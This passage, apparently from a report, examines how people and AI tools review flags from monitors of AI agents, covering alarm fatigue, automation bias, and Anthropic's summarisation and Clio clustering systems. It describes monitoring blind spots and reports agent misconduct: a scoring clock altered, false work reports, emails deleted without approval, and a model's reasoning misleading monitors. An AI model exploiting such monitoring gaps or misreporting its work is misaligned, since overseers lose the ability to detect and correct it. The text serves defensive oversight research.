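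The rarity of each kind of target may also affect accuracy. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players search luggage for 78 kinds of forbidden item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. If something similar happens with transcripts, a team whose real flags are nearly all reward hacks could become good at confirming reward hacks but still overlook a rare case of an agent copying customer data.

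Transcript review also differs from these tasks because its targets are less clearly defined. A tool is easy to define, but Transluce's judges had to decide whether "verified working" was an honest description of a link the agent had never opened. People can widen a category like this as clear examples of it become scarce, a tendency that *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) contrasts with missing rare targets. A reviewer who has seen nothing serious all week might start to call mild exaggeration serious. Image searches don't show which tendency would be stronger in a queue of transcripts.

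### Planting known cases in the queue

Attempts to counteract the low-prevalence effect have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven by Wolfe and colleagues, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of displays in which targets were common and people got feedback on each answer. These bursts also increased false alarms.

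In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues scattered the planted targets through the task instead. In one block, 50 students looked for a letter T among Ls on 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. In another block, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and showed the students where it was after each answer. In that block, the students found more of the Ts on the ordinary displays, and false alarms did not rise significantly. In a later experiment with 32 students, planted targets raised the share of ordinary targets found from 68% to 76%.

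However, when 67 students had to look for both Ts and Os but the planted targets were all the same letter, they became better at finding only that letter. Eye tracking in the later experiment showed that students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen planted most often but did not inspect more of each display, which probably explains why the benefit was limited.

A company could plant transcripts of known misconduct in its review queue in the same way. Airports do something similar with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags, mainly to train screeners and check their performance. Planted transcripts would show how often each reviewer misses a real case, which is otherwise very hard to measure. They might also make reviewers more alert, but if the results for letters carry over, only to the kinds of misconduct in the planted transcripts.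 They would help least with new kinds of misconduct, because the company would have no examples to plant.

Reviewing planted transcripts also takes time. In the experiment with Ts, one display in six was planted. At that ratio, a reviewer who clears 48 flags a day would spend eight of them on planted transcripts and would use up the 103 natural reward hacks in METR's collection in less than three weeks. Having a second person read every flag would take even more time, raising the number of reviewers in the example from 23 to 46. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people read each image.

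### When people stop responding to an alarm

People ignore alarms more often when most of them turn out to be false. In the 1990s, the psychologist James Bliss and colleagues reported that people tend to match their responses to an alarm's reliability, answering a smaller share of alarms when fewer have been real.

This is an example of a more general habit called probability matching. *Probability Matching as a Computational Strategy Used in Perception* explains it with a light that is green 70% of the time and blue 30%. People who match predict green 70% of the time and are right 58% of the time. They would be right 70% of the time if they always predicted green.

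Matching would do more damage in a review queue. If about one flag in twelve has been real, a team that matches will look properly at about 90 of the day's 1,090 flags. Unless something helps the team choose which ones, only seven or eight of those will be real, and about 82 other real flags will get no proper look. Always guessing the more common outcome, the best strategy for the coloured lights, wouldn't help, because a reviewer who called every flag false would be right 92% of the time and catch nothing. Transcript reviewers are paid to open flags, so they are less free to ignore them than someone interrupted by an alarm during other work, and any matching would probably show up in how carefully they read.

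False alarms can cancel the benefit of correct warnings. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) describes two experiments in which people had to locate road hazards, with warning sounds that were sometimes wrong. In the first, an early warning sped up detection by about 400 milliseconds, even when only 80% of the warnings were reliable. In the second, the errors included false alarms, and the warnings didn't help at any level of reliability. The experiments also differed in how common the hazards were, so false alarms may not explain the whole difference in results.

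*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) describes how the American retailer Target failed to act on a real alarm when attackers stole credit card data from it in 2013. Target had installed a $1.6 million malware detector some months before. The detector raised an alarm, and the company's security team in Bangalore passed it on to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. The paper suggests that the staff may have been sceptical of the tool, but the case does not prove that earlier false alarms were the cause.

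### Long shifts and crowded queues

There is much less evidence on how the length of the queue affects accuracy. The closest research is on the vigilance decrement, the tendency of people to detect fewer signals the longer they keep watch. These experiments vary how long people have been working rather than how many items are waiting.

Researchers still disagree about whether long watches reduce people's sensitivity, the ability to tell a signal from everything else, which psychologists measure as *d′*, or their willingness to report a doubtful signal. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the research, describes a 1965 experiment in which people watched for a slightly brighter flash among flashes that came every 3.5 seconds. The experimenters found no fall in *d′*, while others had found consistent falls. If tired reviewers are only becoming reluctant to report, a rule that they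 must report every doubtful case would help, but if they can no longer tell the cases apart, they need a break. Transcript reviewers work at their own pace on varied material, though, so results from watching flashes may not apply to them at all.

A crowded queue also affects reviewers through the way managers measure their work. Alahmadi and colleagues report that some security centres judge analysts by how many cases they close. In Tines' *Voice of the SOC Analyst* (2022), a survey of people who work in security operations centres (SOCs), 54% said their employers measured them by their average investigation time. Both measures reward quick dismissals, and neither distinguishes a hasty dismissal from a careful one.

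The same survey is the likely source of a burnout figure often cited in discussions of alert overload. Srikumar and Nguyen, writing about the review of AI agents, say that 71% of professionals in security centres experience burnout, but they do not name the survey. Tines, which sells software that automates security work and recommends automation in its report, surveyed 468 full-time analysts in the United States through an online polling service, starting in December 2021. Of these, 47.6% said they felt very burned out and 23.7% somewhat burned out, a total of 71.3%, although 69% also said they were very satisfied with their jobs. *How to tackle burnout at the source in the security operations center* (Hinchy, 2024), written by the chief executive of Tines, gives a figure of 63% from the company's 2023 survey of 900 people in the United States and Europe.

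Neither figure is strong evidence about false alarms. In the 2022 survey, 7.3% of analysts named too many alerts as their biggest daily challenge, and 13.9% named a lack of staff. The survey also did not test whether burned-out analysts made more mistakes.

### When reviewers see an AI verdict first

An AI monitor's verdict can mislead reviewers who rely on it too much. Research on this tendency, called automation bias, distinguishes two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow bad advice, as when a reviewer confirms a false flag because the monitor's explanation sounds convincing. They make errors of omission when they overlook a problem because the system did not point it out, as when a reviewer checks only the marked passage and misses something worse further down.

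The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they had a more favourable view of AI. This task is closer to transcript review than image search is, because people had to decide whether to accept a machine's answer. The effect of effort is a reason to check how much work the review software requires for each decision. If a reviewer can dismiss a flag with one click but has to write a report to confirm it, the extra work favours dismissal whatever the monitor's verdict.

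Just knowing that the AI can be wrong does not solve this problem. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged the output of an AI system they knew was usually, but not always, right. The paper concludes that it is hard to give such judges meaningful help. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* is also doubtful about telling reviewers to be more careful, which it says "treats attention as a personality trait".

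Explanations can make people rely on an AI system too much, but they reduce this over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, according to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). A reviewer can easily check a monitor's report that an agent used a colleague's password at a certain step by turning to that step. A verdict that a long transcript contains nothing harmful is much harder to check, because the reviewer would have to read all of it. In METR's tests, o4-mini cleared the agent that altered the scoring clock. A reviewer who read o4-mini's explanation first would have had little reason to look for the alteration.

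*Trusting the Tool* also mentions that having people decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. This is difficult to apply fully to flagged transcripts, because reviewers already know that the monitor flagged everything in the queue. Mixing in unflagged transcripts would hide which ones were flagged, but it would add work and make real cases even rarer in the queue. A compromise that adds less work would be to mark the passage that needs attention but withhold the score and explanation until the reviewer has recorded a verdict. The company could then also measure how often the explanation changes reviewers' verdicts and whether the changes are improvements.

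Deference to AI judgments and the rarity of real incidents may bias reviewers in opposite directions. A persuasive explanation encourages a reviewer to confirm a flag, while a long run of false flags encourages her to dismiss the next one. When a second AI system has already labelled the flag a probable false alarm, both effects favour dismissal, and a real incident is then most likely to be missed.

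### True alarms with harmless causes

Security practitioners do a job much like transcript review. Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 of them and then interviewed 21 from seven security centres. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming. One lead analyst they interviewed said that 99% of the alarms were false positives "but we still have to look at them".

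When questioned further, analysts distinguished two kinds of alarm behind such numbers. In a false alarm, the tool reports a security event that did not happen. In a benign trigger, the tool correctly detects what it was built to detect, but the cause is legitimate or the organisation has decided to accept it. One analyst gave the example of a rule that detects outdated and vulnerable versions of Java. The rule is nearly always right, but many companies run old versions of Java, so it produces many alarms that nobody acts on. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the supposed 99% were benign triggers, so the figure does not measure the tools' accuracy. The distinction may also help explain why analysts in an earlier interview study did not see false positives as a serious problem.

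The flag on the engineer's coding agent would be a benign trigger if her colleague had given the agent permission to use his account. A more accurate monitor would still raise such flags unless it had information about that permission. A company that counts these flags together with the monitor's real mistakes may therefore spend money on a better model when it needs a record of the permissions people have given.

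Analysts often lacked that kind of context. One team spent time investigating a surge of unusual network traffic before learning that someone had installed a new security tool without telling them. The networking staff, who sat next to them, did not know either. Some analysts at outside contractors could not see their customers' network plans, and they tended to report anything suspicious for fear of fines or of looking incompetent. Case quotas, by contrast, reward quick dismissals, so two centres with equally capable staff could reach different verdicts on the same doubtful alarm.

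These accounts of how analysts see their work come from people the researchers reached through senior managers, and they don't measure how often analysts are right. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) reports a small, direct test of accuracy. Twelve employees of a working security centre judged whether real alarms from that centre indicated true security problems, and explained why. Their decisions were correct in 83% of cases, but they could rarely justify them correctly.

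If reviewers were right 83% of the time about both real and false flags, they would confirm 75 of the 90 real flags in the example and 170 of the 1,000 false ones. About seven in ten confirmed flags would be false, because most flags in the queue are false. A second reviewer would have to check all 245 confirmed flags, starting from the transcript whenever the first reviewer's reasons were missing or wrong. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* does not show that people are equally accurate on real and false flags, and its 83% figure is uncertain because the study had only twelve participants.

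## Reviewing summaries before transcripts: Anthropic's monitoring of computer use

Second reviewers and planted cases may improve accuracy, but they add to the amount people have to read. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic reduced the amount reviewers had to read when monitoring computer use, a feature launched in October 2024 that lets its Claude models operate a computer. Reviewers first read a language model's report on everything one user had done, and they opened the original records only if the report gave them a reason to.

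### Why each report covers one user

In this system, an interaction is one prompt and Claude's response to it. Suppose a user asks Claude 300 times to open a web page and click an advertisement. Someone testing a website might make any one of these requests, so a monitor that scores interactions one at a time is unlikely to flag them, and a threshold low enough to flag a single click would flag website testers too. Together, the 300 requests suggest a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks.

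Sumers and colleagues call their method hierarchical summarisation. First, a model compresses each interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, into a summary of a few hundred tokens. The summary records what the user wanted, any effects in the real world, and details such as the languages used. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report that breaks down the user's activity, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions. (Clio, another Anthropic system, looks for patterns across many users.)

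The model's instructions define tiers of harm, with examples, and the tier it assigns determines which reports people review. The model is also told to flag plainly harmful activity that the instructions don't describe. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the instructions had not mentioned.

The reviewer reads the user report first. If she agrees that it indicates a possible violation, she opens the cited interactions and a random sample of the user's interactions.

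Reading all 300 interactions at 10 minutes each would take 50 hours. Suppose instead that the reviewer spends five minutes on the report, then reads the five interactions it cites and ten more that she samples. That takes 155 minutes, about 5% of the time. If the report gives her no reason to go further, she can stop after five minutes. If one report in ten leads to the longer check, the average is 20 minutes per user. These times and sample sizes are invented for illustration, but any such saving comes almost entirely from interactions that nobody opens, so it depends on the summaries being accurate.

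### How Anthropic checked the summaries

Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team, which handles misuse, compared summaries with the original interactions. Some interactions came from real users and others from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately try to misuse the system. The team judged whether each summary was accurate (free of invented content) and complete (including everything important). The possible answers were "Yes", "Mostly" (minor deficiencies), "Partially" (major deficiencies) and "No" (misleading or missing critical information). Among summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), the model released with computer use, 96% were accurate enough to judge harm and 98% were complete enough, meaning they were judged "Yes" or "Mostly".

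At those rates, a user with 300 interactions would have about 12 seriously inaccurate summaries and six with serious omissions. These errors would hardly matter if the user were running a click farm, because the other summaries would show the pattern, but they could matter a great deal if a summary left out the user's only harmful act.

Counting "Mostly" as a pass also allows small omissions that can add up. If every summary recorded that Claude had clicked a link, but not that the link was a paid advertisement, a rater might call each omission minor. The user report built from those summaries would then describe someone testing a website rather than someone committing click fraud. Omissions may also be more common in harmful interactions than in routine ones, which an average over all summaries can hide. Including red-team interactions in the sample reduces this concern, but the overall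 percentages don't show whether harmful interactions have more omissions.

Sumers and colleagues found the quality of user reports harder to measure, because the reports contain more abstract inferences about a person's overall behaviour. They checked the reports during ordinary reviews and say they proved highly reliable. They also compared the assigned harm levels with the reviewers' judgments, calculated precision and recall, and adjusted the instructions to improve both, but they don't report either figure.

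Those reviewers had started from the same reports, so they would rarely have found a violation that a report omitted, and the measured recall was probably too high. To measure recall fairly, people would need to judge some users from the original interactions without seeing the reports.

The post gives no figures for the hours the method saved or the cases it missed. Apart from activity by known red-teamers, the worst behaviour the method found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. This could mean that serious misuse was rare or that the summaries hid some of it. Such gaps are common in this field. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) notes that much of what is known about analysing AI logs is in blog posts and internal evaluation reports.

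### From customers to Anthropic's own agents

Anthropic later applied the same technique to its own agents. In February 2026 it reported that a monitor of its staff's use of Claude Code, its coding agent, raised about 10,000 flags a week. A classifier removed common false alarms, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarised the remaining transcripts and combined the summaries. A researcher read the combined summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, or one for every 500 flags. In the later count, people read 50 transcripts for 100,000 flags, or one for every 2,000, but the two counts may not cover the same kinds of flag.

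To test what this process misses, Anthropic once inserted five transcripts of deliberate misbehaviour from a red-teaming exercise into a day of traffic from its prompt-reading monitor. Four of them reached the researchers. With only five cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to more than 99%. The test covered the false-alarm filter and the summaries together, so it doesn't show which of them caused the fifth transcript to be missed. Anthropic ran no such test for its other monitor, and regularly changed the filters without measuring the effect on recall.

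### What AI summaries leave out

The 2025 validation tested a model that is now two years old. Newer models may write better summaries, but later research still finds omissions, including some that would matter to a reviewer.

Summaries are especially likely to omit instructions about what an agent must not do. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) studied compaction, in which an agent replaces its working record with a summary so that it can continue a long task. In real coding sessions from SWE-chat, the summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than instructions about what to build. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but wait for approval before deleting any. The summary dropped the condition and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails.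 When the user asked the agent to continue, it deleted 10 emails without approval. Agents wrote these summaries for their own use, but a monitor's summary with the same omission would present the deletion as what the user had requested.

Summaries can also include permission that nobody gave. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, examined summaries that agents wrote for the next instance of themselves. Between 0.1% and 1.3% of them, depending on the model, stated an authorisation that the record did not support. The true rates may be higher, because the AI systems that confirmed these errors read only summaries that a set of rules had already flagged. In the engineer's case, one invented sentence about her colleague's consent would make a stolen password look like a benign trigger.

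A summariser that relies on the agent's own account of its work has even less information. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 coding sessions and found that agents' reports mentioned about one action in eleven. A reader with only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the action log. Some omissions are harmless, since readers don't need a list of every file an agent opened, but the reports were no fuller in sessions that later needed human correction. Reports can also be false. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent reported that it had fixed a database's setup, but its code discarded every command meant to create the database's structure.

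An AI system that reads the full record can still be misled by the agent's account. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its cybersecurity incidents, the monitors missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5 because the model's written reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. A summariser could make the same mistake and present it to the reviewer as fact.

Later stages cannot restore what an earlier summary dropped. *Homer* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about long videos from layers of stored descriptions. The researchers traced the system's errors on two sets of videos, and on each, more than three quarters of the errors came from details it had stored too coarsely or not at all.

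### Checking for omissions automatically

Reviewers can check an invented claim against the transcript, but when a summary omits something, there is no sentence to check. The omission may even lead them to think nothing was wrong. *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (2026) describes an AI summary that said a patient's blood pressure had stayed within normal limits on a day when it was abnormally high.

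AI judges have trouble detecting omissions too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested five kinds of remedy on judges of AI-written clinical notes, including changing the prompt and taking several votes. Each changed how readily the judges reported omissions, but none made them good enough at distinguishing complete notes from incomplete ones. People don't reliably catch omissions either. In an experiment the paper cites, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions.

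Judges do better when they are told what a summary should contain. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), a judge based on GPT-4o checked 522 customer-support summaries for the customer's problem, the support worker's promises and general truthfulness. It matched an expert's verdicts better than human annotators did on almost every measure, and worked about 15 times faster. A company could give a judge a similar list for transcripts, with items such as permissions, prohibitions and deleted files. The list would not help with a kind of misconduct that nobody had thought to include.

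*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that doesn't need such a list written by hand. The system learns which facts matter from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were common, then searches the patient's record for important sentences that the AI summary does not cover. Checking each summary costs 3 to 13 cents, so checking 300 interactions at the same price would cost $9 to $39. But a company would first need people to write many transcript summaries for the system to learn from.

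*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests whether a summary includes a particular fact, one fact at a time. It replaces the fact in the source with alternatives of the same kind, leaves the summary unchanged, and measures how much the probability that a language model assigns to the summary changes. The change should be larger if the summary includes the fact. This could show whether a summary includes a known incident, but someone has to choose the fact to test first.

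### Whether a random sample is enough

Anthropic's reviewers read the user report and also opened a random sample of the user's interactions. The sample is more likely to catch harm that the report missed when more of the interactions are harmful. The table assumes a sample of 10 from a user with 300 interactions.

| Harmful interactions among the 300 | Chance that the sample contains at least one |
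|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 3 | 10% |
| 30 | 66% |
| 150 | over 99% |

The sample would almost certainly expose a click farm that the report had misdescribed, but it would nearly always miss a single stolen password. The reviewer would have to read 285 of the 300 interactions to have a 95% chance of finding a single harmful one. Anthropic's ordinary classifiers still scored each interaction separately, which gave some protection against single harmful acts.

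A more serious limitation is that reviewers drew the sample only after agreeing that the report suggested a violation. The sample could therefore help them clear a wrongly suspected user or learn more about one already under suspicion. If the report made a harmful user look innocent, reviewers would not draw a sample and so could not discover the mistake that way.

Sampling ten interactions from every user with a harmless-looking report would add 100 minutes per user and cancel most of the time saved. Sumers and colleagues also warn that having people read unflagged traffic raises privacy concerns and is impractical at the scale of modern AI services. A small random sample across all users would be more feasible. Comparing 300 interactions with their summaries would take about 50 hours, and if reviewers found no serious omissions, the true rate of such omissions would probably be below 1%.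 Few of those interactions would be harmful, though, so the company would still need to plant cases of misconduct to learn how often summaries omit it.

### Linking summaries back to the record

A reviewer can check a summary more easily if each part of it can be traced to the original transcript. *Transect* (2026) presents a tool that divides long agent runs into phases, describes groups of turns within each phase, and records which turns each description covers. The tool leaves judgments about the agent's performance to the human reviewer.

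*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that organises an agent's transcript without having a language model rewrite it. The software groups the user's demands with the agent's actions and responses, and keeps the original text and location of each piece. In most tests, AI monitors were better at identifying decisions that a user should check, and at finding the evidence, when given this arrangement instead of the original material. They were still far from reliable. On real coding sessions, none of the eight models scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three measures.

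Experiments suggest that better displays help people find information they have been asked to look for. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), participants answered questions about agents' runs using either ordinary logs or a visual display called VibeTrace. With VibeTrace, they were right 95% of the time and took 44 seconds on average, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the logs. *AgentGUI* (2026) reports a similar rise in accuracy, from 80% to 93%, in a study with only eight participants.

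Finding an error that nobody has pointed out is harder, and closer to what a transcript reviewer does. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but consequential errors when they read a list of an agent's steps with summaries in between. A new display showed them the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy, so a company that measured only review time would have counted it as an improvement.

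## Grouping similar conversations: Anthropic's Clio

A user report collects one person's activity, but some misuse is spread across many accounts, each sending only a few harmless-looking requests. Anthropic staff noticed one such case through Clio, a system that groups similar conversations. Many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the company's rules, but staff found that the accounts were working together and removed them. Clio lets staff look through the titles of a few thousand groups instead of reading millions of conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024).

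The same method can group the flags in a review queue, but whether reviewers can safely judge a group as a whole depends on what its flags have in common.

### From conversations to named groups

Clio starts by extracting facets, the attributes it uses to describe and compare conversations. Software counts some facets directly, such as the number of turns. For others, a small language model, Claude 3 Haiku, answers a question about the conversation, such as what the user wanted overall, in at most two sentences. The choice of question determines which conversations look alike, so the same conversations would form different groups if the question were about the user's prompting style.

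Next, an embedding model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. These numbers work like coordinates on a map, except that a map needs only two. The model has learned to place texts with similar meanings close together, so a request for "an email that tricks someone into revealing a password" should land near "a message to get bank login details", although they share few words. The individual numbers mean nothing to a reader, but the distance between two embeddings, *x* and *y*, indicates how similar the texts are:

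distance = √((*x*₁ − *y*₁)² + (*x*₂ − *y*₂)² + … + (*x*₇₆₈ − *y*₇₆₈)²)

Clio groups these points with k-means, a fast algorithm. An analyst chooses *k*, the number of clusters, and the algorithm places *k* centres among the points. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats both steps until no point changes cluster.

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then names each cluster. It reads 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 summaries outside it that are closest to its centre, and writes a title and description that fit the first set but not the second. Without the outside examples, many neighbouring clusters might get a title like "Help with code".

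Thousands of clusters are still too many to look through, so Clio arranges them in levels. It embeds the clusters' names and descriptions, divides them into neighbourhoods of about 40, and has Claude propose broader categories for each neighbourhood. Claude then removes duplicate categories, assigns each cluster to the category that fits best, and renames the categories to match what they contain. Clio repeats this until the top level is small enough, reducing the number of categories by about the same factor each time. With *L* levels, that factor is (top ÷ base)^(1/(*L* − 1)), so a three-level hierarchy with 1,000 clusters at the base and 10 categories at the top needs about 100 in the middle.

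Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, including $45 for extracting facets. They assume an average of 1,000 tokens per conversation. At the same price per token, just reading 100,000 agent transcripts of a million tokens each would cost $25,000.

### Six flags in two or three clusters

A small example shows how much depends on *k*. Suppose a monitor raises six flags, and each embedding has two numbers instead of 768.

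| Flag | What the agent did | Position | With two clusters | With three clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Used a colleague's password to restart a server | (1, 1) | A | A |
| 2 | Used an administrator's password to install a program | (1, 2) | A | A |
| 3 | Copied customer records to an outside website | (3, 1) | A | B |
| 4 | Emailed a customer list to a private address | (3, 2) | A | B |
| 5 | Wrote fake hotel reviews | (9, 1) | C | C |
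| 6 | Wrote fake restaurant reviews | (9, 2) | C | C |

Suppose there are two clusters, with centres starting at flags 1 and 5. Flag 3 is 2 units from flag 1 and 6 units from flag 5, so it joins flag 1, as do flags 2 and 4. The centres move to (2, 1.5) and (9, 1.5), but no flag changes cluster, so the algorithm stops. Password misuse and data theft are in the same cluster. If a third centre starts at flag 3, the two end up in separate clusters.

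The algorithm tries to minimise the sum of the squared distances between the points and their centres. A third cluster reduces that sum from 5.5 to 1.5. A fourth reduces it to 1 by splitting two flags of the same kind, and with six clusters it is zero, so the sum can't show how many kinds of misuse there are. The algorithm can also produce the wrong groups when the number of clusters is right. If three centres start at flags 1, 5 and 6, it leaves flags 1 to 4 together and separates the two sets of fake reviews. Programs usually try several starting positions and keep the result with the lowest sum.

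A cluster of flags 1 to 4 could accurately be titled "Agents misusing access to company systems". But if a reviewer opens flag 1, learns that the colleague had given permission, and dismisses the whole cluster, she also dismisses the theft of customer records.

Anthropic adjusts *k*, the number of clusters, to the size of the dataset. It doesn't disclose the values it uses because they could reveal how much coordinated activity can occur without forming its own cluster. Its cost estimate assumes about 100 conversations per cluster. A campaign of ten conversations would be a tenth of a cluster that size, so the cluster's title might not reflect it.

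K-means also assigns every conversation to a cluster, so a unique incident ends up in the nearest one. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which looks for recurring errors in language models, uses an algorithm that groups points in dense regions and leaves outliers ungrouped. If flagged conversations were grouped this way, a reviewer could read the outliers one by one. But even a dense cluster may contain several kinds of error.

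### Copies, similar cases and the same event

Deduplication needs a stricter test of similarity than clustering does. The strictest test is exact matching, which requires every character to be the same. Software can do this with little computation by creating a short fingerprint of each text and comparing the fingerprints. Exact matching works well for prompts that users copy from one another, but it misses copies in which even one word has changed.

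Near-duplicate matching allows small differences. One method counts the short word sequences two texts share, while another compares their embeddings and accepts only very close pairs. Pattnayak, Chowdhuri and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations*, used embeddings to find repeated complaints in support chats at the software company Oracle. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, and treated pairs above 0.95 as duplicates. "App keeps crashing on startup" and "App crashing every time" scored 0.956, so the system kept only one. "I want to cancel my subscription" and "Please stop my membership" scored 0.44, so it kept both, although they mean the same thing.

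The Oracle system removed duplicates only within a single chat. It kept identical complaints from different customers because they show how common a problem is. Similarly, if a monitor flags the same malware request from ten users, a reviewer needs to judge the text only once, but the company may need to investigate all ten users.

Another approach is to show a language model two items and ask whether they are the same. The answer depends on whether the question is about the cause or the event. For example, two agents that both stop before saving a report have failed in the same way, but the failures are separate events. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked about the cause in *ProbeAgent*. Their 961 agent failures formed 461,280 possible pairs, so they used embeddings to settle the clear cases and sent only the 7,449 uncertain pairs to the model.

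Pairwise links can form chains. If flag A matches B and B matches C, all three join one group even if A and C have little in common. When Huang and colleagues used links alone, the 961 failures fell into 23 groups, one of which held 650. Their full method also requires the average similarity within a group to exceed the similarity between any member and any outsider by a set margin. It produced 505 groups, so reading one failure from each would cut the reading by about half.

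Huang and colleagues tested the groups by using the groups' descriptions to sort failures they had held back. The judging model agreed with 91.8% of the assignments under the full method and 78.0% without the group rule. A version that kept the rule but sent no pairs to the model scored 92.1%, so most of the benefit came from checking whole groups rather than the pairwise judgements. These scores measure agreement with a language model, which may be wrong about the causes.

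Repeated agent failures are often easier to match than human conversations. In *Taxi*, a report on software for analysing agents' logs, Dar (2026) points out that much of agents' output follows templates, such as tool names and recurring error messages. A search for a fixed pattern can identify such behaviour exactly, whereas embeddings only approximate it. The search takes almost no computation but misses anything worded differently. Once similar failures are grouped, a person or a model can read a few from each group. *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (2026) does this to reduce the volume of transcripts used to improve an agent.

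The best method therefore depends on what the flags are likely to share.

| Source of the flags | Suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Copied prompts | Exact matching, then near-duplicate matching for edited copies | Misses rewordings and can hide how many people are involved |
| Repeated agent failures | Fixed patterns for known errors, then pairwise questions about cause | Separate incidents can have the same cause |
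| Coordinated accounts | Clustering, then a check of the accounts | Popular harmless requests also form clusters |

Clustering suits the detection of coordinated accounts because it can group similar conversations even when the operators vary the wording. According to Tamkin and colleagues, several of the campaigns Clio found would have evaded simple text matching. But a cluster does not prove coordination, since thousands of students may ask about the same homework. Authorised staff therefore reviewed the suspicious clusters and investigated the accounts. Anthropic takes no automatic action based on clusters alone.

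None of these methods can establish by itself that several flags come from one event, which usually requires facts such as the account, time or target. For example, the four runs in one of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents belonged together because they attacked the same target. Clio's published instructions require the summarising model to leave out all proper nouns, so a summary of those runs would lack the target's name. In safety investigations, staff can still trace a cluster back to individual accounts, but only after the clustering.

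### What the 94% accuracy figure measures

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude generate 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without seeing the topics, then received the list and matched each cluster to the best-fitting topic. It placed 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set, which covered 18 harmful topics such as drug manufacture, the figure was 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which also made the test conversations worse, and partly to overlap between the topics.

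People also checked 5,904 assignments of real conversations to 183 clusters. On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. The clusters' titles were accurate for 99% of those from ordinary conversations and 96% of those from flagged conversations. When a title for flagged conversations was wrong, it was usually too vague about the type of harm.

These tests measure how well Clio recognises topics, and a system could pass them without being able to separate incidents. If two agents at different companies steal passwords, grouping by topic correctly puts both under password theft. A system that put all the conversations on each topic into one cluster would score 100%. The synthetic conversations did not involve real accounts, times or victims, so they contained no incidents to separate. Each topic also had nearly 1,000 conversations, so the result is weak evidence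 of how Clio would handle a kind of misuse that appears only three times. Testing whether clusters separate incidents would require flags that people had already traced to particular events, including similar flags from different events.

Tamkin and colleagues also tested whether Clio's output revealed private information. A language model rated how easily text from a sample of 5,000 conversations could identify a person or small group. It found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations and 1.5% of the summaries, but in none of the cluster descriptions. The same model had been 98% accurate on a separate set of 1,237 examples. This result supports letting more staff see the descriptions without access to the conversations.

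However, the audit does not cover Clio's use in safety investigations. Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check in these investigations so that it can find and act against particular accounts, and it limits access to a few authorised staff. The audit also did not settle whether Clio protects privacy in ordinary use, since *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies ways to extract private information from Clio's output.

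### Correcting a monitor from its clusters

Clusters can show where a monitor repeatedly makes the same mistake. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 500,000 conversations from two weeks in late 2024 on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely concerning). For each cluster, they compared the average rating with the share of conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged, and found a correlation of 0.71.

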